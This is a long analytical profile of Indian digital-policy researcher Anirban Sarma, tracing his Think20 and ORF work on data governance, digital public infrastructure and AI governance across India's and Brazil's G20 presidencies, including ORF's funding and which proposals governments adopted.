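# Anirban Sarma on AI governance, the G20 digital agenda and the Global South

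## Who Anirban Sarma is and where he writes from

Anirban Sarma is an Indian researcher on digital policy at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in New Delhi. He writes about data policy, AI governance, and the public digital systems that Indians use to prove their identity and pay one another. He was a chair of the digital task force of Think20, the G20's group for think tanks, in 2023 and 2024. He co-wrote the book *GeoTechnoGraphy* (2025) and ORF's report ahead of the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026.

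Sarma does not speak for the Indian government, and Indian experts disagree among themselves about much of what he covers. His work is useful mainly because it lets a reader follow how one Indian position on AI rules grew out of earlier positions on other subjects. Over about four years he wrote on data, then on public digital systems, then on AI, for an institution close to India's G20 team.

### Career

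Sarma came to technology policy from media and education. He spent over eight years at UNESCO. According to the World Economic Forum's *Anirban Sarma* profile, he designed and managed its projects on media development and access to information in Bangladesh, Bhutan, India, the Maldives, Nepal and Sri Lanka. He then became Chief International Outreach and Communications Officer at the National Digital Library of India, a project of the Ministry of Education. An earlier staff profile from the Observer Research Foundation lists him as Deputy Director of its Kolkata office and a senior fellow at its Centre for New Economic Diplomacy. It also lists a spell at Weber Shandwick, a public affairs agency. None of these posts, as the profiles describe them, involved building or testing AI systems.

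Sarma is Director of the Digital Societies Initiative according to his Observer Research Foundation (ORF) profile, but Director of the Centre for Digital Societies according to his World Economic Forum profile. ORF is the better authority on the name of its own unit. The Forum's profile may be only partly updated, because it also lists him as a senior fellow. The unit is probably new, since neither name was in the menu of centres on ORF's website in May 2025.

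### The G20, Think20 and the Global South

Sarma addressed much of his work to the G20, a forum of nineteen countries, the European Union and, since September 2023, the African Union. T20 Brasil, the group of think tanks that ran Think20 under Brazil, said the members accounted for around 85 per cent of world output and about two-thirds of world population. The G20 has no treaty and no staff of its own. The presidency passes to a different member each year, and the host sets the priority themes. The Stimson Center's *India's G20 Presidency* explains that continuity depends on the "troika" of outgoing, current and incoming presidencies.

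The G20's work runs on two tracks. Finance ministries and central banks lead one, and foreign ministries lead the other, the Sherpa Track, named after the heads of government's personal representatives, or "sherpas". Digital policy belongs to the Sherpa Track. Officials in the Digital Economy Working Group negotiate text over the year, ministers meet to settle it, and some of it reaches the leaders' declaration at the summit. The declaration does not legally bind members, but a sentence in it matters if a ministry at home acts on it or the next presidency continues the work.

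G20 members find it hard to agree even on wording. They unanimously supported all but one paragraph of the G20's *Outcome Document and Chair's Statement* (2023), from the digital ministers' meeting in Bengaluru, and India issued that paragraph as a chair's summary. The equivalent meeting in Cape Town two years later ended with the G20's *Digital Economy Working Group Chair's Statement* (2025). A chair's statement rests on the host's authority, so it is weaker evidence of what the other governments accept.

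India's G20 presidency in 2023 was one of four in a row held by developing countries, from Indonesia in 2022 to South Africa in 2025. Sarma and his colleagues use the term "Global South" in this setting. It means the developing and emerging countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Middle East, and it is a political grouping more than a geographical one (India lies north of the equator). Its members differ in income and in their technology sectors, but they share the complaint that richer countries write the rules. The G20 admits only the larger of them as individual countries, and T20 Brasil acknowledged the standing criticism that the forum leaves out the voices of poorer states. So when an Indian author writes on behalf of the Global South within a G20 process, most of those countries are not members in their own right.

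Think20 began in 2012, under Mexico's G20 presidency. It is one of the G20's official engagement groups, which stand outside the negotiations and send in recommendations. Most of these groups press for a constituency, such as business, trade unions, women or young people, while Think20 is meant to supply research. ERIA (2023), an economic research institute serving the ASEAN countries and East Asia, described it as an "ideas bank". T20 India's seven task forces had 131 chairs and co-chairs from 37 Indian and 88 international institutions, according to its *Think20 newsletter* (2023).

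This process produces two kinds of document. One is the policy brief, which carries its authors' names. For the Indian round, ERIA's *T20 Call for Policy Briefs Abstracts* (2022) required researchers to submit an abstract by 10 January 2023. The secretariat and the task force members selected from the abstracts, and the chosen authors delivered drafts in April. The drafts were reviewed, fact-checked and checked for plagiarism before the final versions in June. The briefs then served as background material for the closing communiqué.

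A task force statement is the collective text of the task force and ranks higher than a brief. T20 India's *Think20 India Communiqué* (2023) took its recommendations from the seven official task force statements, and drew on the briefs and suggestions from the public as further sources. Ideas in both briefs and statements have passed a review, but those in a statement have also survived a discussion among people from many institutions and can go directly into the communiqué that the organisers hand to governments.

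Brazil's organisers described the division of labour in more detail. Each of their six task forces had two lead co-chairs, one Brazilian and one foreign, who ran the selection of briefs and the discussion of the recommendations. Lead co-chairs could not submit a brief to their own task force, and ordinary co-chairs could not submit one on their own subtopic. The Brazilian government (2024) also required every brief to have co-authors from different think tanks and countries.

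### Digital public infrastructure, by example

The term that recurs most in Sarma's G20 work is digital public infrastructure (DPI). It means shared digital systems that can work together and that both government and private firms can use to build services. India's version has three layers, for identity, payments and data sharing.

Suppose a woman in rural India has no bank account and wants to claim a state benefit for low-income households. She goes to a bank's local agent, gives her Aadhaar number (a twelve-digit identity number open to every resident) and presses a finger to a scanner. The bank sends the number and the print to the Aadhaar authority, which checks whether they match. With her consent, the authority also returns her name, address, date of birth and photograph. This satisfies the bank's duty to know its customer, so it can open the account without paper documents. This identity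 layer confirms who she is but doesn't determine whether she qualifies for any benefit.

The data layer is used to establish her eligibility. The welfare department needs proof of her income, which another office has already certified. She authorises the department to fetch the certificate from DigiLocker, a government service through which public bodies issue digital documents. If she later wants a loan, she can share her bank records in the same way. A licensed intermediary called an account aggregator can send her transaction history from her bank to the lender, for a purpose and period she has agreed to, but cannot read it.

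She has asked the bank to link her Aadhaar number to the new account, and a central directory records which bank now holds the link. To pay her, the department sends a payment order with her number and the amount. The payment system looks up her bank in the directory, and the bank credits her account, so no official handles cash. She can withdraw the money from the agent with another fingerprint or, if she has a phone, pay a shopkeeper through the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money instantly between accounts at different banks.

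Because the systems are reused, neither the bank nor the department had to build an identity system, and a small lender can use the same connections as a large one. Reuse also means that a fault in one layer spreads to the others. If worn fingerprints fail to match, or the number still points to an old account, a woman who is entitled to the benefit may not receive it. India has been recommending this model to other countries. Researchers at Ashoka University, an Indian university, consider Aadhaar and UPI enormously successful as systems that the state promotes and offers freely to all residents, but they also find "critical gaps in social appropriateness", which they trace to legal, social and political ambiguities.

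Sarma's task force belonged to Think20. The Indian government had a separate, similarly named G20 task force on digital public infrastructure (DPI), under Amitabh Kant, India's G20 sherpa, and Nandan Nilekani, the founding chairman of the Aadhaar authority. Northeast Herald's *New Delhi releases 'Report of India's G20 Task Force on Digital Public Infrastructure'* credits the government task force with the work that led the G20 to accept a definition of DPI.

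### ORF's money and its ties to government

The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) began in 1990, as India was opening its economy. In *The Beginning*, its account of itself, ORF says it offers "non-partisan, independent" analysis and commits to bringing Indian voices and ideas to the forums that shape global debates. An institution can do both, but the second aim gives it a reason to present India well.

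The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) publishes quarterly lists of the contributions it receives from each donor. Its *Domestic contributions received* runs from April 2016 to March 2025, and its *Foreign contributions received* continues to March 2026. For April 2024 to March 2025, the latest financial year that both cover, the entries total about ₹37 crore from domestic donors and ₹18.5 crore from foreign ones (a crore is ten million), or roughly $6.5 million in all.

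| Selected donors, April 2024 to March 2025 | ₹ crore | Share of all declared funding |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance Industries | 22.5 | 41% |
| Aramco Asia India | 8.5 | 15% |
| Gates Foundation | 4.2 | 8% |
| US Department of State | 2.2 | 4% |
| Google, Microsoft and Facebook together | 1.7 | 3% |
| India's Ministry of External Affairs | 1.6 | 3% |

Reliance, the conglomerate that owns India's largest mobile operator, Jio, has a direct commercial interest in digital policy. It provides two-fifths of ORF's income, and ORF can spend most of that money on general costs such as salaries and rent. ORF lists the payments as "Core Funding & General Grant", and they appear in every quarter since April 2016 except one. Nearly all the other domestic donors pay for specific projects. Losing Reliance's funding would change the nature of the organisation in a way that losing a single project would not.

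The Indian government's direct share is small, and in that year it was smaller than the US State Department's. The Ministry of External Affairs is absent from the domestic list from January 2021 to September 2022. It reappears in the last quarter of 2022, when India took over the G20 presidency, and it paid about ₹4 crore over calendar 2023. ORF doesn't name the projects, so the lists don't show whether this money was for the G20.

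Foreign funding has since grown to about ₹29.5 crore in the year to March 2026. Close to two-thirds of it came from the Gates Foundation, a prominent supporter of digital public infrastructure in developing countries. The MacArthur Foundation's *Observer Research Foundation* page lists a smaller grant of $50,000 in 2026 for a policy brief on AI for inclusion and related activities.

ORF's closer tie to government is through its work. It was the Think20 secretariat during India's presidency, a role its chairman and president discuss in the annual report of the Observer Research Foundation (2023), and it organised the closing summit in Mysuru. T20 India's *Think20 Handover Event* (2023) describes the ceremony that opened the Indian round, where ORF's president, Samir Saran, welcomed the guests on behalf of the G20 Secretariat, the India G20 team and the sherpa, an unusual role for a think-tank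 president.

The Raisina Dialogue, India's main annual conference on geopolitics, is a similar standing arrangement. ORF organises it with the Ministry of External Affairs, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. *Raisina Dialogue 2026* (2026), published by the High Commission of India in Colombo, announced that Prime Minister Narendra Modi would inaugurate that year's edition and called the event "India's flagship conference", but did not mention ORF.

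None of this shows that a donor or a ministry ever changed anything Sarma wrote. The lists don't link any payment to his texts, and ORF's donors over the years include Huawei and Lockheed Martin, whose interests barely overlap. ORF also deserves credit for publishing the amounts. But influence rarely requires an instruction, because researchers know who pays for the building and which ministry is the partner for the next conference.

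Sarma's institution helped to organise India's G20 year, so his praise for India's digital systems needs support from a more independent source. His word deserves more credit when he finds fault with what the government has done or asks for something it has not done, because the institution's ties to the government would sooner incline him to praise it.

### Whose view a text represents

ORF lists twelve publications by Sarma from April 2022 to September 2024. He wrote two of them alone, both for "Expert Speak", ORF's series of short commentaries. The first, from December 2023, looks ahead at the spread of DPI, and the second, from September 2024, is about online news. These two pieces are the best evidence of his own views, though that evidence is limited.

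The other ten have between two and nine authors. A co-author has at least agreed to put his name to the whole text, so it is fair to hold Sarma to its main recommendations. It is less fair to attribute a particular sentence or statistic to him, especially when there are many authors. The order of names may help a little. He is listed first of four on the June 2022 recommendations to the electronics ministry about its data governance policy, and seventh of nine on a book about women who led India's response to the pandemic.

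Policy briefs for Think20 also fall into this class. The disclaimer in T20 South Africa's *The DPI Approach to Building Accessible and Resilient Health Systems* (2026) attributes the views in a brief to its writers, not their organisations. A brief by ORF staff therefore does not necessarily represent ORF's position, let alone India's.

Task force statements and communiqués are collective texts. The chair helps set the agenda and steer the drafting, which gives him more influence than any other single member, but he has to leave out anything that members from other institutions and countries won't accept. Sarma was willing to support the proposals in these texts publicly, but some may have been colleagues' ideas, and he may have preferred stronger, weaker or different ones.

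Some texts fall into more than one of these classes. ORF credits *The G20 Digital Agenda*, a World Economic Forum paper from November 2023, to Sarma and Sebastian Buckup, an executive at the Forum. In the foreword, the two men thank the members of the Forum's Global Future Councils, its expert advisory groups, for "critical" contributions, so an unknown part of the content is other people's. Sarma signs the foreword as chair of the Think20 task force and as deputy director at ORF.

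## Data and digital public infrastructure in India's G20 year, 2022 to 2023

### The draft data policy of 2022

Before he wrote for the G20, Sarma worked on how India's ministries should share the data they hold. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *National Data Governance Framework Policy* (2022), a draft for consultation, proposed an India Data Management Office. The office would set rules for all government data and run a platform where Indian researchers and start-ups could request datasets. The datasets would contain only non-personal data, such as rainfall readings, or personal data that officials had anonymised. The ministry discussed the draft with more than 250 stakeholders, according to the newspaper Business Standard, and took comments until 18 June.

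*National Data Governance Framework Policy* (Ajaykumar, 2022), a response to the draft of the same name, gave recommendations from four ORF researchers, including Sarma. ORF's website lists the four alphabetically by first name, so Sarma's name coming first doesn't show how much he wrote.

The four worried mainly about how much discretion the new office would have. The draft did not specify who would run the office, and they wanted its composition written into the policy, with room for outside experts and civil society. The office could refuse a request for a full dataset, and they asked for clear criteria for refusals. It could also charge fees, which they thought would defeat the purpose of a public platform.

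They also wanted a firmer standard of anonymisation. Pseudonymised data replace a name with a code, which anyone with the right additional information can trace back to the person. Anonymised data should not be traceable in this way. The four recommended the "motivated intruder" test used by the UK's data protection regulator, which checks whether someone trying to identify a person in the dataset could succeed. They wanted the office to hold suppliers to the standard before any data were transferred.

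The ORF researchers made specific criticisms of the ministry's draft, though their institution had reasons to be polite, but they accepted its basic plan. Others did not. Bailey, Shah and colleagues, in *Comments to MEITY on the Draft National Data Governance Framework Policy*, doubted that a platform with restricted access was the best way to help start-ups. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, argued in *Take 2* that the draft failed to deal adequately with privacy and citizens' rights. The ORF researchers also did not object to a clause that let the office give Indian users priority or exclusive access, which became awkward once Sarma began asking other countries to pool their data.

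### Sovereignty and the data commons

In November 2022 Prime Minister Modi promised that "data for development" would be integral to India's G20 presidency. The phrase means collecting, sharing and analysing data to help meet the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. Sarma and Samir Saran, ORF's president, discussed the promise a month later in *India will prioritise data for development at G20* (Hindustan Times, 2022).

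They recommended that governments apply AI and large-scale analysis to their existing datasets and use drones, geospatial mapping and AI to create new ones. In India, they wrote, drones were already scanning the terrain, and analysts were combining the footage with other data to make very detailed maps.

The question of who may use the results is harder to settle. Data sovereignty gives a government control of data from its own territory, while a data commons lets every country use pooled data. Saran and Sarma asked for "a prudent balance" between the two and proposed reciprocity as the norm, so that countries could both share development data and benefit from them. They did not explain what a country would have to contribute in return for the data it used. A strict rule of exchange would shut out poor countries with few usable datasets, and a loose one would leave data-rich countries giving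 more than they received. India's draft policy, which gave preference to Indian users, would be hard to reconcile with either rule.

The article appeared the day after a G20 side event in Mumbai, and many of its principles, including reciprocity, also appear in the Observer Research Foundation (ORF) report on that event. ORF co-hosted the event with India's G20 secretariat and foreign ministry, which the article does not mention. The article is therefore better evidence of a position that ORF shared with officials than of Sarma's own thinking. It is also uncritical in places, repeating without evidence the G20 sherpa Amitabh Kant's claim that data had done in three years for India's "aspirational districts" (poorer districts chosen for special attention) what would otherwise have taken six decades.

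They also wrote that India was "about to launch" a major programme to share anonymised government data. The nearest equivalent, a platform called AIKosh, opened in March 2025, according to an answer in India's upper house, the Rajya Sabha (2025). Data owners on AIKosh set their own terms of access under a 2012 policy, which suggests that the 2022 draft never replaced it.

### Eight proposals for the G20

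Sarma developed these themes into a programme with Debosmita Sarkar, then a junior fellow at ORF. They submitted it as a Think20 policy brief, *Using Data to Advance the 2030 Agenda* (Sarma and Sarkar, 2023), one of 323 that year by Saran's count in ThePrint. Sarma was a chair of the task force that received the brief, an arrangement that Brazil's rules would have barred a year later.

They identified three obstacles. One is inequality in data: rich countries can collect and use far more than poor ones, and some communities never appear in the datasets at all. Another is the patchwork of privacy and security laws, made worse by information systems that cannot exchange data. The third is a shortage of skills and institutions, particularly for applying AI to old datasets. Against these they set eight proposals:

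1. a common minimum framework for protecting development data;
2. easier movement of such data across borders, with model contract clauses and shared standards;
3. a manifesto for open data, written by a new G20 group called Data20;
4. a G20 repository of open datasets;
5. a consortium of companies and government departments to find new uses for old datasets;
6. an international network of institutes to create new ones;
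7. new funding, including a Global Data Innovation Fund;
8. an annual conference to set targets and measure progress.

The common minimum framework has four parts. Each government would check whether its data protection law suits development data and, if not, amend it or add guidelines. It would strengthen the institutions responsible for data and help contractors anonymise the data they process. It would draw up a list of essential security measures, and teach data protection to people who work in development. Two G20 working groups, on development and on the digital economy, would oversee the framework. But Sarma and Sarkar never defined the minimum. They set no test of anonymisation, although Sarma had co-signed a recommendation for one the year before, and they specified no consequence for a country that fell short.

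The repository would be built in two steps. Governments would first build national collections of open data, with India's existing open data portal as one model. A central G20 Institutional Digital Repository would then either host those datasets or link to them. The brief leaves this choice open, but it matters because a linked dataset stays on a national server, where the government can correct or withdraw it. Hosting would leave a copy elsewhere and raise the question of whose law governs that copy.

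Data20 would be an engagement group, like Think20, made up of data scientists, development practitioners and technology policymakers. It would write its manifesto with bodies such as the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which certifies open software and data, and would then steer the manifesto's implementation. But engagement groups only make recommendations, so a Data20 could have drafted the manifesto but would have depended on ministries to implement it.

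The Global Data Innovation Fund is the least detailed of the four proposals. Sarma and Sarkar wanted it to complement the Data Gaps Initiative, an existing G20 programme to improve official statistics that was then expanding to cover climate and household data. They asked members to "conceptualise and identify mechanisms" to sustain the fund, but did not specify its size, contributors, rules or recipients. More practically, they suggested a menu of the grants, loans and tax incentives that G20 countries already offer and could adapt.

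### A crop record on its way abroad

These proposals would have had to resolve many questions. Suppose an Indian state's agriculture department keeps insurance claim records that list each farmer's name, identity number, plot boundaries, crop and losses to disease. A scientist in Brazil wants the records to test a model that predicts outbreaks.

Consent is an obstacle because a farmer who gave her details to claim insurance never agreed to foreign research. India's 2022 draft would have avoided this problem by accepting only anonymised data. But it also gave the "data principal" the right to decide how data could be used, and Sarma and his three colleagues asked whom this meant. The farmer's permission would limit every later use if the term meant her, but she would have no say if it meant the department that shared the dataset.

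The department deletes her name and number, but the plot boundaries remain. Anyone with access to land records could use those boundaries to find the owner, so the dataset fails the motivated intruder test. Replacing plots with village averages would probably fix this, but the scientist could then no longer see how the disease moves from field to field. The right compromise between protection and usefulness depends on the research.

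The request then goes to the data office. Under the draft, officials could judge the scientist's purpose invalid, release only part of the dataset or restrict it to users in India. They could deny the scientist access even if the data were perfectly anonymised.

Suppose the office agrees and the file goes into the G20 repository. Indian officials regard it as anonymous, but a Brazilian regulator might decide that someone could still identify the farmers. The scientist would then be holding personal data and need a legal basis for it. A model contract could forbid the scientist to re-identify anyone, but it could not override Brazilian law. Sarma and Sarkar saw this difficulty and hoped that governments would first make their privacy rules compatible and eventually harmonise them. Their minimum framework would not have achieved that by itself, because each government would have reviewed its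 own law without having to accept another government's judgement.

### The task force statement

Sarma chaired Task Force 2, which dealt with DPI, alongside Sharad Sharma of iSPIRT, a technology think tank in Bengaluru. The Global Solutions Initiative's *TF-2* lists the two as chairs and the remaining members as co-chairs. The group's collective statement, T20's *Our Common Digital Future*, names 21 members from 21 institutions. Twelve of them were based in India, and both coordinators came from ORF.

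The group's most distinctive recommendation was a "techno-legal" approach to regulation, in which legislators write the principles into law and engineers build technical rules into the system so that it blocks breaches as they happen. With the account aggregator, for example, engineers can store the customer's consent in a digital record, along with its purpose and period. The bank's system checks this record before it releases any data to a lender, so a request made after the period has ended fails. Under ordinary regulation, the data might already have moved by the time an inspector discovered the breach, if one discovered it at all.

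This works well for conditions that a computer can check. Software can confirm that valid consent exists and has not expired, but it cannot determine whether the customer understood it or had any real choice, and it cannot track the data once the lender has them. A mistake in the rule also affects everyone at once. The task force paired the approach with data protection law and "checks and balances", but did not explain how someone the system had wrongly refused would appeal.

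The members also wanted governments to base digital services on open standards, which any developer can use without depending on one supplier. They suggested independent "steward" institutions to look after DPI as needs change, and held that no single entity should control its governance. This standard is demanding for India too, since one government authority runs Aadhaar.

They asked the G20 for a permanent working group on DPI in the Sherpa Track, to develop common principles, coordinate standards, assess risks and spread good practice. They also asked it to mandate further work on AI in the coming year, including on how DPI could help more countries benefit from new AI applications.

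Sarma shared the chair with a technologist, so nobody can safely call the techno-legal idea his.

### What the governments accepted

The G20's digital ministers met in Bengaluru on 19 August 2023, and the leaders met in New Delhi in September. G20 drafters use "endorse" to express stronger support for a text than "welcome", and "take note of" when members are making no commitment to it.

| Proposal | What ministers or leaders agreed | Result |
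|---|---|---|
| **Sarma and Sarkar's brief** | | |
| Common minimum framework for data protection | Leaders endorsed separate G20 principles on data for development | No common framework |
| Easier cross-border flows | Both supported "data free flow with trust", subject to national law | Principle only |
| Open data manifesto and Data20 | Nothing | Absent |
| Repository of datasets | Both welcomed India's plan for a repository of DPI | A different kind of repository |
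| Consortium for old datasets | Nothing | Absent |
| Network for new datasets | Nothing | Absent |
| Global Data Innovation Fund | Leaders welcomed a capacity-building initiative on data | No fund |
| Annual conference | Nothing | Absent |
| **Task Force 2 statement** | | |
| Techno-legal approach | The DPI framework allows for governance "embedded into digital technologies" | Optional |
| Open standards | DPI "can be built on" them | Optional |
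| Independent stewards | Governance "may include accountable institutions" | Optional, and not necessarily independent |
| Working group on DPI | Leaders created a new working group, on the empowerment of women | Absent |
| Further work on AI | Ministers welcomed Brazil's plan to take up AI | Taken up by the next host, without a mandate |

The year's main achievement was the G20 Framework for Systems of Digital Public Infrastructure (DPI), which the ministers attached to their outcome document. It divides DPI into technology, governance and community, and lists principles such as inclusion, interoperability, privacy, human rights and a way for users to seek redress. The ministers called it "voluntary and suggested" and left the choice of technology to each country. They also accepted proprietary software alongside open source, and added protection for intellectual property. The task force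 had asked for "publicly developed open standards" and funding without lock-in, so the governments' position was noticeably more favourable to private suppliers.

The words "repository" and "data for development" make the brief look more successful than it was. India's Global DPI Repository collects tools and countries' experience of building digital systems, which would be of no use to the scientist who wanted crop records. The G20 leaders' declaration contains a commitment on data for development, but Modi had announced that theme six months before Sarma and Sarkar published their brief. The leaders only took note of the One Future Alliance, India's proposal to help poorer countries pay for and build DPI, so even the host government could not get firm support for an idea that involved money.

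The leaders reaffirmed the G20's 2019 AI principles, favoured a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation and promised further discussion of international AI governance. *The G20 Gathers*, published just before the summit by GMF, an American think tank, had judged new commitments unlikely because members were so divided on AI, and expected them to write the rules in other forums, such as the G7. It also called the wording on DPI "carefully caveated" and pointed out that India's data breaches and worries about entrenched inequality there showed how hard the principles would be to follow.

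### Whether the task force had any influence

Some of the brief's language reached Think20's final communiqué of 31 July. T20 India asked the G20 to promote open data, find ways to pool development data, "rejuvenate legacy datasets" and fund "robust data ecosystems". Both quoted phrases also appear in Sarma and Sarkar's brief, and the task force statement has no comparable passage. Since Sarma co-wrote the brief and was a chair of the task force, it is a fair guess that the passage came from him or Sarkar, although officials and ORF had been talking about legacy datasets since the Mumbai event. The communiqué's chapter on DPI also kept the techno-legal approach and the request for a working group, but left out Data20, the dataset repository and the innovation fund.

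It is unclear whether Think20's work influenced the governments. Chaudhuri (2023), of Carnegie India, another think tank in New Delhi, followed the negotiations in *Decoding the G20 Consensus on Digital Public Infrastructure*. After the first meeting of officials in February, few people expected a consensus. In April the best hope was a light paragraph on DPI, and by June nineteen of the twenty negotiating teams were moving towards agreement. Chaudhuri credited four rounds of official talks, dozens of bilateral meetings, and the work of the Indian government, the UN Development Programme and the World Bank, but did not mention Think20. According to PIB, the Indian government's press office, the presidency also had the Kant and Nilekani task force to guide its work on DPI.

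The dates also suggest that Think20's communiqué had little influence on what the ministers agreed. Think20 issued it less than three weeks before they met, when most of the negotiating teams had been moving toward agreement for over a month. Members may have passed ideas to officials informally before then, and ORF was well placed to do so. But the task force and the government both started from India's existing systems, which is enough to explain why their texts on DPI are similar.

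## Carrying the agenda to later presidencies, 2023 to 2025

### The gap between presidencies

Brazil took over the G20 presidency from India in December 2023, and with it the choice of themes. Digital projects can easily lapse when the presidency changes, because the G20 has no permanent staff to continue them and the new host wants projects of its own. In May 2023, ORF and the World Economic Forum had started an initiative to keep digital work going from one presidency to the next. It led to *The G20 Digital Agenda*, a white paper whose foreword Sarma signed with Sebastian Buckup.

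The World Economic Forum lists 24 members of the working group behind the paper, including ORF's president, Samir Saran, and executives from IBM and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. Sarma is not listed, which is another reason not to attribute any particular proposal in the paper to him.

The working group chose five themes for each host to revisit:

- digital inclusion, access and trust;
- the cybersecurity of emerging technologies;
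- investment in digital health and sustainability;
- digital infrastructure, including DPI and data flows across borders;
- digital skills.

The themes were so broad that almost any host could claim to be working on them. The plan for continuity relied mostly on India, Brazil and South Africa holding the presidency in succession, which would let them build on each other's work. The group suggested a standing body to certify digital skills, but nothing to maintain the agenda as a whole after South Africa's presidency ended in 2025.

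Its formal proposals on AI were thin. The G20 would endorse shared AI security practices against global threats, look for ways to govern them and run trial projects on accountability. The proposals also included standards in health and sustainability to reduce bias and make AI tools more inclusive. They did not specify who would write the practices or the standards, or by when.

The chapter on skills contains a more interesting idea, which is not among the formal recommendations. Training one AI model can occupy a huge computer cluster for months, so researchers without access to such machines cannot learn how to do it, and the expertise stays in a few rich companies. The group suggested that governments investing in large infrastructure projects should negotiate access for academics and start-ups as part of the deal. It drew partly on the US National AI Research Resource, then a proposal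 to give under-represented research groups data and computing power.

The same chapter warns against public digital systems that are located in a country but designed and managed remotely by outsiders. These "black-box" systems may be cheap and quick to install, and may satisfy a government's wish to keep data in the country. But local engineers do not help design or maintain them, so the country stays dependent on its supplier, and the group expected long-term growth to suffer. The warning also applies to India when it offers its systems abroad.

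### India's model abroad

Sarma made the case for those offers a month later in *Imagining 2024 digital public infrastructure's global footprint*, an article he wrote alone, published by the Observer Research Foundation. He argued that DPI is cheap and easy to scale, that India's presidency had made it known everywhere, and that several countries would set up the first parts of their own systems in 2024.

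His evidence was a list of countries. Nine developing countries were building national identity systems with help from MOSIP, an open-source identity platform that India set up in 2018. Another eight had signed memoranda giving them free access to India Stack, India's collection of identity, payment and data systems. Sarma listed 13 places with agreements on UPI: five Western countries (France, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia), four Gulf states (Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Oman), India's neighbours Nepal and Bhutan, and Singapore and Hong Kong. Japan was considering UPI, and the European Union had made encouraging statements about DPI.

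MOSIP is the best of this evidence, because a country that builds its identity system on the platform has actually adopted it. The platform is also open source, which makes it easier to inspect. Sarma raised the count to 11 countries in a 2024 revision of the article for the Observer Research Foundation, and added that over 95 million people had benefited. A memorandum commits a government to much less. An agreement on UPI may only make cross-border payments easier, as the French one was meant to, without changing how people in France pay each other.

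Brazil complicates the argument because it built its own digital systems. Sarma called Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, "a near equivalent" of UPI and compared the country's open finance system to India's consent-based data sharing. These examples support the general idea of public digital systems, but they also show that a large developing country can have them without importing India's.

Sarma ended with AI. He thought the large volumes of data involved in DPI could help train AI models if governments firmly upheld privacy and security. India was experimenting with "confidential clean rooms", protected computers in which a developer can train a model on sensitive data under strict technical controls. These could prevent leaks, but they would not settle whether a woman who gave her details to open a bank account had agreed to their use in training a model.

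### Objections and replies

The term DPI is vague, and the governments that adopted it kept it vague. Under the 2023 definition, which Chaudhuri quotes, the systems "should" be secure and able to work together, and they "can" use open standards. Because this wording expresses hopes, an insecure system running on closed software would not clearly fall outside the definition. The ministers also called DPI "an evolving concept" that countries may adapt and call by other names, and the G20 chair's statement from Cape Town repeated this in 2025. This flexibility probably made agreement possible, but it also lets a ministry call almost any large government database DPI and benefit from UPI's good reputation.

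The risks to people are more serious. Failed fingerprint checks can cost people their benefits, and surveillance becomes easier when many offices use one identity number, because the state can join records that it used to keep apart. Accountability is weak if the government that runs the system also investigates complaints about it. The white paper acknowledged some of these dangers, including threats to privacy, data breaches and imbalances of power, but it also counted greater government control over technology and data as an advantage of DPI. Sarma's article a month later did not discuss exclusion or surveillance.

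Defenders of DPI can reply that the older systems also excluded people, often more of them. Sarma cited the International Monetary Fund, which credited India's systems with helping to support 87 per cent of poor households during the pandemic. He also cited a World Bank report that DPI helped India reach 80 per cent financial inclusion in six years, when it might otherwise have taken fifty. The Institute for Competitiveness' *Technology Development and DPI* (2024) repeats a UN Development Programme estimate that DPI could accelerate global growth by 20 to 33 per cent.

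The pandemic figure is the strongest, since it concerns money that reached people in an emergency, but 13 per cent of poor households got nothing and the figure doesn't show why. The comparison with fifty years is a guess about an India without DPI, and the government was also running a national campaign to open basic bank accounts. The growth estimate is a projection, and the loose definition makes it hard to know what it covers. Sarma's own figure, that over 99.9 per cent of adults use Aadhaar for public services, measures reach, not how often the system wrongly turns someone away.

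Defenders also answer that law can control the risks, as a 2025 book on DPI that Sarma co-edited argues. *Decoding digital public infrastructure for India's future*, an extract published in The Sunday Guardian, calls strict compliance with India's data protection act "crucial" for health data, especially on explicit consent. It also predicts that the act will place substantial duties on FASTag, the electronic road toll system. This is a better answer than the 2023 article gave, though a privacy law does little for people whose fingerprints are too worn to scan.

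On this evidence, India's systems reach very large numbers of people quickly. The case for exporting them is weaker, because it depends on whether the importing country has regulators and courts that can correct mistakes, and Sarma's list of agreements doesn't cover this.

### The Brazilian task force

In 2024 Sarma led Think20's task force on inclusive digital transformation with Bruno Bioni of Data Privacy Brasil, a research organisation. The group had 21 members, as many as India's 2023 task force. Twelve members of the 2023 group were based in India, but only three members of the 2024 group came from Indian organisations. Seven came from Brazilian ones, and most of the others worked in Africa, Europe or elsewhere in the Americas.

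T20 Brasil's *Task Force 05 Statement* made five recommendations, on connectivity, DPI, data governance, AI and the integrity of online information. For AI, it called for a global accountability framework to monitor risks and open high-risk systems to public scrutiny. It said that impact assessments and external audits should be mandatory for such systems, and that qualified researchers should have access to data.

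Suppose a welfare department buys an AI system that flags suspicious claims. For the impact assessment, officials would have to work out in advance who might wrongly lose a benefit and how they could appeal. An outside auditor would then test the system's results, for instance by checking whether it flags claimants from one district far more often than similar claimants elsewhere. Independent researchers could use the data to check the auditor's conclusions. The techno-legal approach Sarma's Indian task force had recommended would not catch this kind of fault, because software can obey every rule about consent and access and still treat people unfairly.

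The members did not define high-risk AI, or say who would appoint the auditors or what would happen to a system that failed. The G20 could not have made the checks mandatory, since each of its members would have had to pass its own law. The recommendation is a sensible standard for national legislation, but it is far from a working global framework.

They also asked governments to invest in "publicly accessible computational resources" to correct the imbalance in technological capability between countries. The white paper had made a similar proposal on access to computing power in the body of a chapter. It was now a formal recommendation, but still had no budget, location or rules for sharing the machines.

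Data20, which Sarma and Sarkar had proposed in 2023 as an engagement group of experts, returned in a new form. The original group's main weakness was that it could only have sent recommendations to governments. The Brazilian version fixed this by combining members of the existing engagement groups with representatives of every working group in the Sherpa Track, so officials would take part from the start. A permanent high-level panel would keep the discussion coherent as the host changed each year. But the body would have been large and cumbersome, and the proposal did not specify whether its officials could commit their governments to anything. Sarma probably had a hand in Data20's return, since the name came from his earlier brief.

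### Rights and data justice

The Indian task force focused mainly on how to build DPI well, and proposed open standards, independent stewards and legal rules built into the technology. The Brazilian task force started with the people digital systems had harmed. Its members wrote that digital transformation had in many cases "fueled or facilitated discrimination, exclusion and violence", especially in the Global South, and they named refugees, indigenous people and people with disabilities among those facing barriers.

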